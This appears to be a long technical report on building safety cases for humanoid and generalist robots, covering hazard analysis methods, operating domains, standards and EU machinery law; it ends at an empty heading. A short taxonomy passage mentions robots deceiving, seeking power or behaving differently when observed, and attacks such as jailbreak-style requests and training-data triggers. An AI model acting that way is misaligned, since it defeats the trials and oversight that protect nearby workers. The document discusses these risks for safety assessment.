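# Safety cases for humanoid and general-purpose robots

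## Safety cases, and what is new about humanoid robots

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. This definition comes from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. "Acceptably safe" means that some risk will remain. A safety case covers a stated use and environment, not a machine in general, so someone has to check the argument again when a robot moves to a different job. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, usually to satisfy a regulator. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) say that a newer and more uncertain system needs a more detailed argument.

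Humanoid robots have a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base, and their makers want them to work in places built for people. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineers' association IEEE, counts more than 160 models from over 120 companies. It also finds that current standards lack the tools to measure a balancing robot's risk, which leaves each manufacturer with the whole burden of proving that its robot is safe. A safety case is an established way to do this.

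### Origins and criticism

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Previously, regulators wrote detailed rules and operators showed that they complied. Safety cases shifted work from the regulator to the operator. The regulator now sets a goal, and the operator chooses how to meet it and argues that its methods are good enough. Habli and colleagues explain that this approach appeals in fast-changing industries because written rules lag behind the technology. Other British industries adopted safety cases after disasters of their own, among them offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people.

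The method has serious critics. A review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 described how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating. Industries adopted them because they look sensible. It seems fair to treat a safety case as a way to expose reasoning to criticism, which helps only if someone competent criticizes it.

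### The parts of the argument

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers, publishes the current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, a claim is a "goal" and must be a full sentence that can be true or false. A "strategy" explains how several smaller goals support a larger one, and a "solution" points to evidence. A "context" fixes the scope of a claim, an "assumption" is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a "justification" gives the reason for a choice. Arrows connect these elements and may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

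Here is one branch of an invented argument for an industrial robot arm that stacks boxes behind a fence:

- Goal 1: The stacking cell is acceptably safe for the people who work near it.
- Context of Goal 1: One arm stacks one type of box, inside a fence with a single gate.
- Strategy: Argue over each hazard in the risk assessment. (A hazard is a potential source of harm.)
- Assumption behind the strategy: The risk assessment lists every credible hazard.
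- Goal 2, one of several under the strategy: The arm stops before a person who opens the gate can reach it.
- Solutions for Goal 2: a test report on the gate switch, a calculation of how often the stop circuit fails dangerously, and a measurement of the arm's stopping time.

A reviewer can challenge any part of this argument. If the owner adds a second gate, the context no longer holds and the evidence no longer covers the claim. If the risk assessment missed a hazard, the assumption is false, and good test reports lower in the argument cannot make up for it. SCSC also notes that drawing an argument in GSN does not show that it is true.

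Evidence also becomes outdated. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, warn that when a robot's software changes and nobody reruns the checks, the evidence no longer matches the claims. This is an ongoing problem for robots that receive regular software updates.

### Breakdown, misjudgement and misuse

Suppose a robot carrying a box walks into a worker kneeling in an aisle, perhaps because a position sensor in the robot's knee failed or the circuit that should have stopped the robot did not respond. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective control functions working correctly, including when components fail. Each such function, for example stopping when a person comes near, is a safety function. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function with a performance level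 (PL) from a, the lowest, to e. The grade depends largely on the PFHD, the average probability per hour that the function fails dangerously.

But perhaps every part worked, and the software mistook a kneeling person for a carton even though the cameras delivered clean images and the computer ran normally. Failure rates do not cover this kind of error, because no part failed. Adding a second identical computer, a standard remedy for breakdowns, would not help, because it would make the same mistake. Car engineers call this part of the problem safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning freedom from unreasonable risk caused by the limits of a system that has not broken down. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes the automotive SOTIF standard as being about showing that a vehicle's normal behaviour is safe. The evidence has to come more from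 varied situations, such as kneeling people, bad light and reflective clothing, than from the reliability of parts.

A person may also have caused the collision. A colleague may have loaded the box to twice its permitted weight, or an intruder may have taken control of the robot over the network. A manufacturer can foresee overloading, and a draft standard from ISO, the international standards body, covers reasonably foreseeable misuse of balancing industrial robots. The risk of deliberate attack is harder to quantify, because attackers look for weak spots and accident statistics give little guidance. Prather and Keller list malicious control among the risks of humanoids because the machines are networked and constantly sense their surroundings. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concerned physical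 safety, with less attention to cybersecurity and standards.

### How a fence and a power switch make a robot safe

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes the classical arrangement in its technical manual. The robot has a fixed task, and its movements are predictable as long as the objects it handles and its surroundings stay the same. OSHA cautions, though, that a complex program may contain rare movements that surprise people. Fences, locked gates and light curtains (rows of light beams that detect anyone who crosses them) separate workers from the robot while it runs automatically. When someone enters, the robot usually puts itself into a safe state, most simply by cutting its power. An arm bolted to the floor then brakes and stays where it is.

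A worker who must be inside the fence with a live robot, for example to teach it a new movement, holds a switch that stops the robot if the worker lets go or squeezes too hard. In this mode the robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second.

OSHA also wants a separate risk assessment for every application, even for identical robots in the same plant, because one may stand beside a wall and another beside a walkway. Assessors can do this when each robot does one job in one place. It also helps that the safety argument barely depends on the quality of the robot's program, since the gate switch still stops the arm even if a bug ruins a pallet of goods.

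Fenceless operation, meaning work near people without a physical barrier, predates humanoids. "Collaborative" robot arms share space with workers, either by slowing and stopping as a person approaches or by limiting the force of any contact. But their safety cases still rely on a defined task and a stop that leaves the machine harmless.

### What a walking robot with a trained policy loses

ISO's draft applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. Braking every joint and switching off is a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but Prather and Keller write that engineers must assume a humanoid locked in the same way is unstable. A humanoid relies instead on an active safe state, such as balanced standing, which needs power and working control to hold. Machinery standards generally expect machines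 to be fail-passive, meaning that they reach a safe state by removing power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting hole in certification the "fail-passive gap". An emergency stop used to complete a branch of the safety argument, but the safety case for a humanoid must also address the risk that the stop makes the robot fall.

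A humanoid also has no fixed task. It is sold as one machine that can do many jobs, including some that nobody has thought of at the time of sale. It is unclear how OSHA's rule of one assessment per application applies to a robot that can be given a new task in a spoken sentence. McDermid and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complex, only partly observable settings and to goals that people state incompletely. For example, a human porter told to "clear the aisle" knows to leave the fire extinguisher where it is, but a robot may need to be told.

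The safety of an autonomous system depends partly on where it operates. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers for years with a good safety record, but on tracks that the public cannot easily enter. McDermid and colleagues observe that the same humanoid would pose different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory. Their framework for autonomous systems, SACE, therefore begins by defining the operating context. SACE also supplies the system-level part of Habli and colleagues' BIG argument.

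The last loss concerns the program itself. Many new robots act through a learned policy, a trained model that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. Instead of writing its rules one by one, engineers start with a neural network, in effect a formula with a huge number of adjustable settings. A training procedure then alters the settings until the output matches recorded demonstrations or scores well in simulation.

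A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction, such as "put the blue tote on the lower shelf", and outputs actions. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes its role as translating intent into physical joint positions. The model typically produces a short series of target movements. Motor controllers carry these out, and the cycle repeats with new images. One humanoid may contain several learned policies, such as one that controls the legs to keep the robot balanced and a VLA that directs the arms.

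*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that classical safety cases depend on predictability. Engineers build to a precise specification and understand how the components behave. With a trained model, developers find out what it can do by trying it after training. The paper is mainly about generative AI, and the comparison with robots is only partial, because the maker can still know a robot's weight, reach and maximum joint torque whatever the policy does. But an assessor cannot look up how a VLA will respond to a worker on a ladder, and tests can cover only a sample of such situations.

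How much this matters depends on how much of the robot's behaviour is learned and whether the learning stops. Prather and Keller sketch a scale from 0 to 4. At level 1, trained models do particular jobs, such as processing images, while ordinary code decides what the robot does. At level 2, a policy trained in advance plans the actions and conventional control executes them. At level 3, the planning policy keeps learning while the robot works. That looks close to unworkable for a conventional safety case, since the tests would have been run on a model that no longer exists. A policy that changes only when the maker releases an update is easier to handle, provided someone reassesses each release.

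### A warehouse aisle and a living room

As an example, a humanoid carries totes (lidded plastic crates) along a warehouse aisle that workers also use. It walks on two legs, no fence separates it from the workers, and a VLA directs its handling of the totes. The illustrative figures are a mass of 70 kg, a centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, and a top walking speed of 1 m/s. The mass is close to the 66 kg average that Prather and Keller give for current models.

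The warehouse owner can partly make up for what the humanoid's safety case lacks by narrowing the operating domain, meaning the tasks, places, people and conditions the case covers. The owner can limit the robot to totes below a certain weight, keep it to marked aisles with a level floor, train every worker who enters, and keep the public out. These limits bring the robot's task much closer to a fixed one. The robot must still balance, and its policy is still a trained one, though it has a smaller range of situations to handle.

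The owner of a similar robot in a home might tell it to tidy the living room without defining "tidy". The furniture gets moved, and the people present may include a toddler who hugs the robot's leg. The main industrial standards do not cover household use, because ISO (2025) excludes household products from ISO 10218-1, its revised standard for industrial robots, and the draft standard for balancing robots excludes homes.

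Opinions differ on how much worse the home is. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports the view of Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit that children, pets, clutter and changing light make homes far harder than factories. That is one company's opinion, and iMerit has reason to stress the need for more data because it sells data services. In their survey of uses, Prather and Keller rate home assistants a moderate risk and put privacy and over-reliance ahead of physical harm, but in their market chapter they warn that a falling machine of more than 60 kg could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. For a robot of the mass assumed here, the warning seems the better guide.

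The top claim of the warehouse case is that the humanoid, carrying totes within a stated weight limit through the marked aisles at up to 1 m/s, is acceptably safe for the workers who use those aisles. To support this claim, the maker and the warehouse owner will need a hazard analysis, evidence of compliance with standards and law, calculations and bench measurements of stopping, contact and falling, and mathematical proofs about the software layer that limits the robot's movements. They will also need tests of the components that detect people, experiments with runtime monitors (which watch the robot in operation and trigger a safer behaviour when needed), trials of the learned behaviour, including attempts to misuse it, and records from robots already at work.

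## Hazard analysis: what could go wrong, and for which tasks

A safety case that addresses hazards one by one from a list does not cover any hazard the list omits. Engineers draw up this list for machinery by following ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment and safe design. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the industrial robot standard, had six paragraphs on identifying hazards. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 revision replaces them with a single requirement to assess the robot's risks according to ISO 12100.

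### Risk assessment under ISO 12100

The assessor starts with the machine's limits: its intended use and foreseeable misuse, the space it moves in, the people who come near it and its working life. The assessor then identifies the hazards. ISO 12100 separates a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to the hazard, and from the harm that may follow. In the warehouse, a 70 kg humanoid that might fall is a hazard even in an empty aisle. A worker walking beside it is in a hazardous situation, and a broken leg would be the harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies this sequence to robots that take their plans from language models.

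For each hazard, the assessor estimates the risk from the severity of the harm and its probability. The probability depends on how much time people spend near the hazard, how often the dangerous event happens and whether a person could get out of the way. As an invented example, suppose the humanoid falls once in 1,000 hours, and workers come within its reach 200 times in an eight-hour shift, for five seconds each time. Someone is within reach for about 3.5% of the shift, so a fall near a person should happen about once in 29,000 hours. Across a fleet of 20 robots, it should happen about once in 1,440 hours, or 180 shifts. This calculation assumes that falls are no more likely when people are around, which is doubtful because a robot near people has to brake and sidestep more often. In practice, many assessors use categories such as "rare" and "frequent" instead of numbers.

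If the risk is too high, the designer reduces it in a fixed order. Inherently safe design comes first, such as a lighter robot or a lower top speed. Safeguards come next, such as a sensor that slows the robot when a person approaches. Warnings and training come last, because they work only if people notice and follow them. The assessor then estimates the risk again and checks whether any measure has created a new hazard, such as an emergency stop that makes a humanoid fall over.

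The procedure is general enough to fit almost any machine, but this generality is also its weakness. *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025) notes that ISO 12100 and related rules give no guidance on assessing intelligent and collaborative robots, so an assessor still needs a way to identify the hazards.

### Looking for unsafe commands

One older method of hazard analysis is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers work out how each component could fail and what would follow. Fault tree analysis instead starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Both methods work best when accidents begin with something breaking.

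System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, meaning who or what sends commands to what, and what feedback comes back. Next they look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) takes from the method's handbook. Here they are for the command "stop and stand still", which the warehouse humanoid's safety controller sends to its legs:

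- The command does not come when it should. A worker steps into the aisle and the robot walks on.
- The command comes when it should not. The robot has one foot in the air and a heavy tote held out in front, and an abrupt stop topples it.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The controller cuts motor power before both feet are on the floor.
- The command ends too soon or lasts too long. The robot starts walking again while the worker is still kneeling in front of it.

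Finally, the analysts ask how each unsafe action could happen. The robot might start again because the tote blocks its camera's view of the worker and the software treats the path as clear whenever it detects no one. This can happen even when nothing has broken. To prevent it, engineers can set and test a requirement that the robot resume only after its sensors have a clear view of the floor ahead.

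*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a real design, a two-armed research prototype called MammoBot. The robot holds patients with weak upper bodies in position for a breast X-ray, which staff cannot do because of the radiation. The team mapped the procedure in eight stages with radiographers, engineers and patient representatives. At each stage they asked what would happen if the robot's action were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. These five guide words come from SHARD, an adaptation of the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured team brainstorm from the 1960s. The team then used STPA to analyse the actions of the radiographer and the patient.

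Many of the hazards came from timing and from misreading the state of the system, even though every component was working. A radiographer might accept the patient's posture before the patient had settled, or a patient might move before the arms had returned to rest. The team added a waiting period after each change of posture and a new check after every interruption. The method partly explains why so many timing hazards were found, since two of its five guide words are "early" and "late". Still, the warehouse has many similar hazards, such as a worker handing over a tote and letting go before the robot has gripped it.

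STPA is harder to complete for a learned policy. *RL-STPA* (2026) observes that its steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained neural networks. An analyst can list a VLA's dangerous outputs fairly easily, but finding out why it would produce one is much harder and relies largely on trials. STPA is also a worst-case method, so it does not estimate how often a scenario will occur.

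### SOTIF's four areas

The automotive standard on SOTIF, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that have not broken down. It sorts the situations a system may meet by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

- **Known and not hazardous:** a worker stands upright in good light, and the robot gives way.
- **Known and hazardous:** the engineers have learned that the robot takes crouching workers for cartons.
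- **Unknown and hazardous:** the robot makes the same mistake, but nobody has noticed.
- **Unknown and not hazardous:** a worker wears a bulky costume for the staff party. Nobody planned for this, but the robot copes.

Engineers address known hazards by retraining the detector, adding a sensor or forbidding the situation, and then testing the result. To find unknown hazards, they look for triggering conditions, the particular circumstances that expose a weakness, through analysis, simulation and trials in varied surroundings. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes verification as aimed at the known hazardous area and validation at the unknown one. It also explains that the search is hard because an obstacle in a certain place may be dangerous only when other obstacles stand in certain other places. Varying one condition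 at a time would miss such a hazard.

Engineers cannot measure the unknown hazardous area directly. They infer that it is small when a long and varied search finds little that is new, so the inference depends on the quality of the search. Prather and Keller report that this kind of analysis is still uncommon in robotics, and conclude that robots with complex, highly variable behaviour need it.

### What humanoids and generalist robots add

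Prather and Keller's study group puts stability first. Standards for other robots require the maker to prevent hazards from tipping over. The group argues that this is impossible for an actively balancing robot, whose maker can only reduce the risk and judge what remains. The risk grows with the robot's weight, its load and the momentum it may build up, and also depends on the surroundings.

A humanoid's balance control is part of its safety system, so the software that does the robot's job also keeps people safe. In a hazard log, failures per hour are a poor measure of falling, because a fall depends on what the robot is doing and where. The same robot might rarely fall with empty hands on a dry floor but fall much more often when carrying a full tote on a wet one. It may also hit someone when it throws out an arm or takes a quick step to stop itself falling.

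The group also lists overtrust as a hazard. A human shape leads people to expect human understanding, so a worker may assume the robot has noticed them because its head is turned their way. The group considers most warehouse risks manageable if makers apply existing standards, but asks for more guidance on crowded aisles and handovers. This assessment is based on expert judgement rather than accident records.

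*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader taxonomy, with three branches, for robots that accept open-ended instructions.

Contextual hazards, which depend on the situation, can be physical or semantic. Engineers can often describe physical hazards, such as a collision or a fall, mathematically as a set of states to avoid. Semantic hazards depend on what things are and what people do with them. For example, a blanket on a chair and a blanket on a space heater may have much the same geometry, but the second could start a fire. Sinha and colleagues hold that nobody could list all the constraints needed to avoid semantic hazards.

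Misalignment covers behaviour that goes against what people want or value even though the user meant well. The robot may plan badly, or plan well and act badly, as when it picks up a bag of crisps and crushes them. It may also describe a sensible plan and then do something else. The category also includes rude gestures, behaviour that merely feels unsafe, and long-term risks such as deception and power seeking. The evidence cited for the last two comes mainly from work on AI in general. For a tote carrier these risks seem less pressing than falls, though a policy that behaves differently when people are watching would undermine any trial.

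Adversarial actors are people who misuse or attack the robot, for example by wording a request to get around its restrictions, planting a hidden trigger in its training data, or feeding it false sensor readings.

The taxonomy barely covers faults such as worn gears and broken wires, so it can only supplement the older methods. It is most useful for identifying hazards that a machinery assessor would not think of.

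### A hazard log for two robots

A hazard log records each hazard and what the maker has done about it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends recording who or what could be harmed, the conditions that trigger the hazard, the signs that would reveal it, and its severity. The log below is a shortened example with illustrative ratings. The first five rows cover the warehouse humanoid, and the last covers the household robot, which would need its own safety case.

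| Hazard | Cause | Severity | Exposure | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot falls onto a worker | Slip, push, power loss or abrupt stop | High | Many times per shift | Limit speed and load; stand still with both feet down when someone is close |
| Robot walks into a worker because the stop function fails | Broken sensor or faulty circuit | High | Many times per shift, but only during a fault | Duplicate the critical parts; meet a required performance level |
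| Robot passes a crouching worker too fast and too close (SOTIF) | Detector takes the worker for a carton; no part has failed | High | Several times per shift, at low shelves | Treat every unexpected object as a person; test with crouching people |
| Tote falls on a worker's foot | Colleague has overloaded the tote | Moderate | Weekly | Weigh each tote at pick-up and refuse heavy ones |
| Intruder steers the robot or blinds its sensors | Weak network security or false signals | High | Unknown | Authenticate commands; keep the stop function off the network |
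| Blanket catches fire on a heater (semantic) | Robot told to tidy up treats the heater as a shelf | Very high | Whenever it tidies near a heater in use | Allow soft items only in approved places; ask when unsure |

Duplicate parts do not help with the crouching worker, since no part has failed. The measure in the log does not rely on recognition, but it also makes the robot slow down for real cartons, so a manager under pressure to move more totes may want to switch it off.

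A robot may also be unable to tell an attack from an accident. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same error in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A good response to bad lidar data therefore addresses part of both problems. But the assessor can estimate how often reflections occur and has no comparable basis for estimating attacks, so the row for attacks has no exposure rating.

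In the household row, the robot may work gently, make no physical error, and be back on its charger when the fire starts, so a stop button would not help. Sinha and colleagues describe this delay between the mistake and the harm as typical of semantic hazards. Some benchmarks test whether models recognise such dangers, but a good score would not supply the hazards missing from the log.

### Writing an operating domain for open-ended tasks

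A robot that accepts any sentence as an instruction seems to have no limits of use, which is where ISO 12100 begins. The practical answer is to limit what the robot will do, whatever people say to it. Written out in full, the warehouse owner's limits could read:

- **Tasks:** pick up, carry and put down a closed tote of up to 10 kg. The robot declines everything else.
- **Places:** marked aisles with a dry, level floor.
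- **People:** trained workers, who may stand, walk, kneel or crouch. No visitors.
- **Conditions:** lighting above a stated level, and no other robot in the same aisle.
- **Leaving the domain:** if a condition no longer holds, the robot puts down the tote, stands still at the side of the aisle and calls a person.

Each line of the domain definition needs a way to enforce it. A rule against wet floors works only if the robot or a supervisor can tell that the floor is wet. The line about people should include awkward postures. If the domain covered only upright workers, the safety case would omit a worker crouching in the aisle, whom the robot could still encounter.

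The same approach works less well in a home, but still helps. If the household robot may put soft items only in the laundry basket or on the sofa, the blanket stays off the heater even if nobody thought of heaters. A list of permitted actions protects against some hazards missing from the log, which a list of forbidden actions cannot, but it makes the robot less useful. The robot must also recognise the sofa correctly, and someone may have left hot hair straighteners there. For the people line, Prather and Keller offer a scale from 0 (complete separation) to 4 (children, old people and patients). The warehouse is at level 2 (trained people), while a home can easily reach level 4.

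Testers then have to choose situations from the domain. Hodge and colleagues describe three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "the robot, carrying a tote, meets a crouching worker". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a distance of 1 to 5 m, a load of 0 to 10 kg and lighting from dim to bright. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as 2 m, 8 kg, dim light and grey overalls. Six conditions with five values each give 15,625 concrete scenarios for a single encounter.

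Nobody will stage every scenario with a real robot. A reasonable selection includes the everyday tasks in roughly the proportions in which they occur, at least one scenario for every row of the log, and extra scenarios at the edges of the domain, such as the heaviest tote in the dimmest permitted light. Prather and Keller suggest varying the behaviour, the surroundings and the disturbances, such as pushes. Hodge and colleagues automate part of the search with two language models on a laptop. One model proposes scenarios and the other criticises them. A simulator then runs the results, and the scores guide the next round. In simulation, their system found more hazards than baseline methods.

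Choosing "representative" tasks is still a judgement, and the safety case should include the reasons for it. Prather and Keller concede that there are more possible combinations than anyone could write tests for. They add that nobody has explicitly proven that a humanoid that does well in set tests will also do well at real work. How many trials each scenario needs is a separate, statistical question.

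### No method shows that the list is complete

Hazard analysis depends on people thinking of the right hazards. Several studies have examined how well they do this by comparing the hazard lists that different teams or methods produce.

The most informative study for safety cases is *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006). Two contractors were competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with the same vehicle-mounted equipment, and each kept a hazard log. Halfway through the assessment phase, one log listed 46 hazards and the other 40, but only 22 appeared in both.

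The researchers estimated the total number of hazards with a method that biologists use to count animals. If one team finds N₁ hazards, the other finds N₂, and N₁₂ are common to both, the estimated total is N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂. The teams had found 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common, which gives an estimate of about 84. Together they had found 64, leaving about 20 that neither had listed. By the end of the phase, their logs held 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common, so the estimated total was 47, of which they had found 46.

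The early gap partly reflected different designs and optional features that the ministry later dropped. The estimate may still be too low, because the formula assumes that the teams search independently. If both find the obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones, the overlap is large, which lowers the estimate. These teams followed the same safety standard and used similar techniques. Two humanoid makers today would probably miss even more of the same hazards, because neither has decades of accidents to learn from. The contractors also gave the same severity rating to only 23 of the 35 shared hazards.

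Other comparisons are less encouraging. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two matched teams that examined the same blood-thinner clinic on the same day. One team used structured what-if questions and found 61 risks, while the other used a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72. Less than half of each list appeared in the other. The teams had different members, and the FMEA session lasted six hours while the other lasted two, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the method. *PHAs at Identical Plants* reports that, across identical chemical plants, a hazard was as likely to be recognised at only one site as at all of them.

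*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees by having 21 students analyse a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. STPA accounted for 44% of the software safety requirements, FMEA for 33% and fault trees for 23%. STPA also took longest, averaging 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. The three shares add up to 100%, so they describe how the pooled results divide among the methods. They suggest that STPA produces longer lists of requirements, at least for beginners, but they don't measure what proportion of all the relevant requirements each method finds.

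A better test would compare the list of hazards with what later goes wrong, as *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests. Caseley and colleagues cite an early experiment of this kind by Suokas, in which HAZOP had identified 71% of the hazards in accident reports. Humanoids do not yet have enough accident history for such a comparison.

Some engineers think the complaint about completeness is overstated. A 2016 post on a safety engineers' mailing list, *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, recommends stating an objective criterion, showing that the list is complete by that criterion, and then asking what the criterion leaves out. For the humanoid, the criterion might be that the list covers every command in the control structure, at every step of carrying a tote, for each of STPA's four types of unsafe control action. A reviewer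 can check that, but it leaves out hazards from anything missing from the control structure, such as a pallet parked in the aisle.

This is also the best argument for a narrow operating domain, because a team has some chance of finishing the analysis of one task in a few aisles. Combining methods also helps, as Potts and colleagues recommend. The studies suggest that a second team, preferably one that includes people who have worked in such aisles, helps at least as much as a second method. Both approaches will still miss hazards that nobody involved can imagine.

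The owner will learn of hazards missing from the log only when something unexpected happens. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, calls for periodic review because it is difficult to declare hazard identification complete. In the warehouse, the owner should treat any event without a row in the log as a surprise, including a near miss. The owner should then add a row and, if the potential harm is serious, narrow the robot's operating domain until a safety measure is in place. If new rows become rare while workers are still reporting what they see, that is some evidence that the list is nearly complete.

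## Compliance with standards and law

Published standards already describe how to address many of the hazards in a hazard log. A humanoid's maker can follow a standard for insulating a battery cable or grading the reliability of a stop circuit, then use the test report as evidence in the safety case. Standards that apply to a machine that balances are harder to find.

### What a compliance claim contributes

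A compliance claim has the form "the robot meets standard X". It supports a safety claim only if the measures in X are good enough against the hazard and X was written for this kind of machine and workplace. Few reviewers would dispute either condition for a robot arm behind a fence. For a humanoid, the second condition often isn't met. A rule that an emergency stop must cut the power, for example, was written for machines that don't fall over when they lose power.

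In the European Union, complying with standards also has a legal effect. EU product law sets broad safety requirements, and standards fill in the technical detail. ASTOR, a Polish robot supplier, describes ISO 10218 as doing this for industrial robots. A standard becomes "harmonised" when the EU cites it in its Official Journal. A machine that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. A standard that has been published but not cited in the Journal does not give this presumption, so ISS, the Serbian standards institute, marks the cited standards in its catalogue.

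Even a harmonised standard is voluntary, so The Robot Report's *Are suppliers ready for new robot safety standards?* (2026) is imprecise when it describes the new ISO 10218 as becoming "mandatory" for robots with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU law. A maker may meet the law in another way, but must then demonstrate compliance without the presumption that comes with following a harmonised standard. Makers of walking robots have little choice but to do this, because the standard they need does not exist yet.

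### Which standard covers a robot that balances

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main standard for industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot alone and treats it as an incomplete machine, because many hazards depend on the tool and the job. ISO's *Robotique — Exigences de sécurité — Partie 2* (2025) covers the finished application, from integration to decommissioning. Part 1 does not apply where the public or non-working adults have access, and it also has a gap inside the factory. In 2025, MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, circulated the proposal for a new standard on balancing robots. The proposal's justification is that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around.

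Standards for mobile machines also leave gaps. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which move goods through warehouses as the tote-carrying humanoid would, but MTA's notice lists balancing robots as outside the standard's scope. The American R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots, with one part each for the maker, the integrator and the user. ANSI, the US standards body, explains that Part 1 is primarily for structured and semi-structured sites where people are trained to work with the robots. The warehouse fits that description, and its owner can take a list of duties from Part 3, which is new in 2026. But the 2026 edition of Part 1 repeats the 2020 text without technical changes, so its requirements predate the current humanoids. ISO is preparing an international equivalent, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots — Part 1*, which also excludes robots that balance.

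ISO 13482 covers robots in homes, shops and hospitals, and its 2014 edition is still current. Its revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial service robots and sets requirements for physical contact with people, but excludes industrial and medical uses. ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported fourteen months later that the revision was still unpublished. An earlier draft, CEN's *Robotics* (2024), has no requirements for carrying people, so it would not cover a household robot lifting a frail person out of bed and carrying them to a chair. In North America, UL 3300 covers service, education and entertainment robots for consumer and commercial use.

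ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is the standard meant for walking robots. It was a committee draft under consultation in June 2026, and in September Le Fil Robotique found no publication date. A draft for public enquiry has to follow, and usually a final draft after that, so the standard will almost certainly not be ready when new EU machinery law takes effect in January 2027. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began on 9 January 2026, a step towards a European standard that the EU could later cite.

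Even after publication, the standard would leave parts of the warehouse case uncovered. Part 1 deals with the robot, and a later Part 2 will deal with fitting it into a particular application. The draft excludes hazards from severe conditions such as freezers, so a cold store would need its own argument. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so the standard would cover a humanoid when it walks by itself but not when a worker steers it by remote control. A maker who relies on remote operators to rescue a stuck robot should cover both modes in the safety case.

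### The EU Machinery Regulation

On 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace a 2006 directive. INRS (2025), the French institute for workplace safety, lists cybersecurity and autonomous mobile machinery among the regulation's new requirements. The supporting standards are also late. INRS expected a first committee draft of the cybersecurity standard, prEN 50742, in summer 2025 and hoped that the EU would harmonise it before the regulation applied.

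Under the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), makers of most machines may assess conformity themselves, but an outside body must do it for six categories. Four are conventional hardware, such as vehicle lifts. The fifth is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The sixth is machinery with such systems built in, though the outside body assesses only those systems.

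For the warehouse humanoid, a neural network that recognises people and triggers a stop is the clearest candidate for the category. The VLA that handles totes probably falls outside it, provided that something else protects the workers. A learned balance policy is harder to classify because, although it is mainly used for walking, it also carries out the stop if the robot's safe state is balanced standing. A maker whose safety case relies on the policy for that stop would struggle to argue that it has no safety function.

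The European Commission can add categories, but it has to consider accidents, near misses and data on harm from at least the previous four years. Few humanoids have worked for that long, so there will be little evidence for adding them for some time. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* calls the regulation a "limited and conservative" answer to the European Parliament's 2017 request for a law on smart robots.

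### What moving machinery to Section B changes

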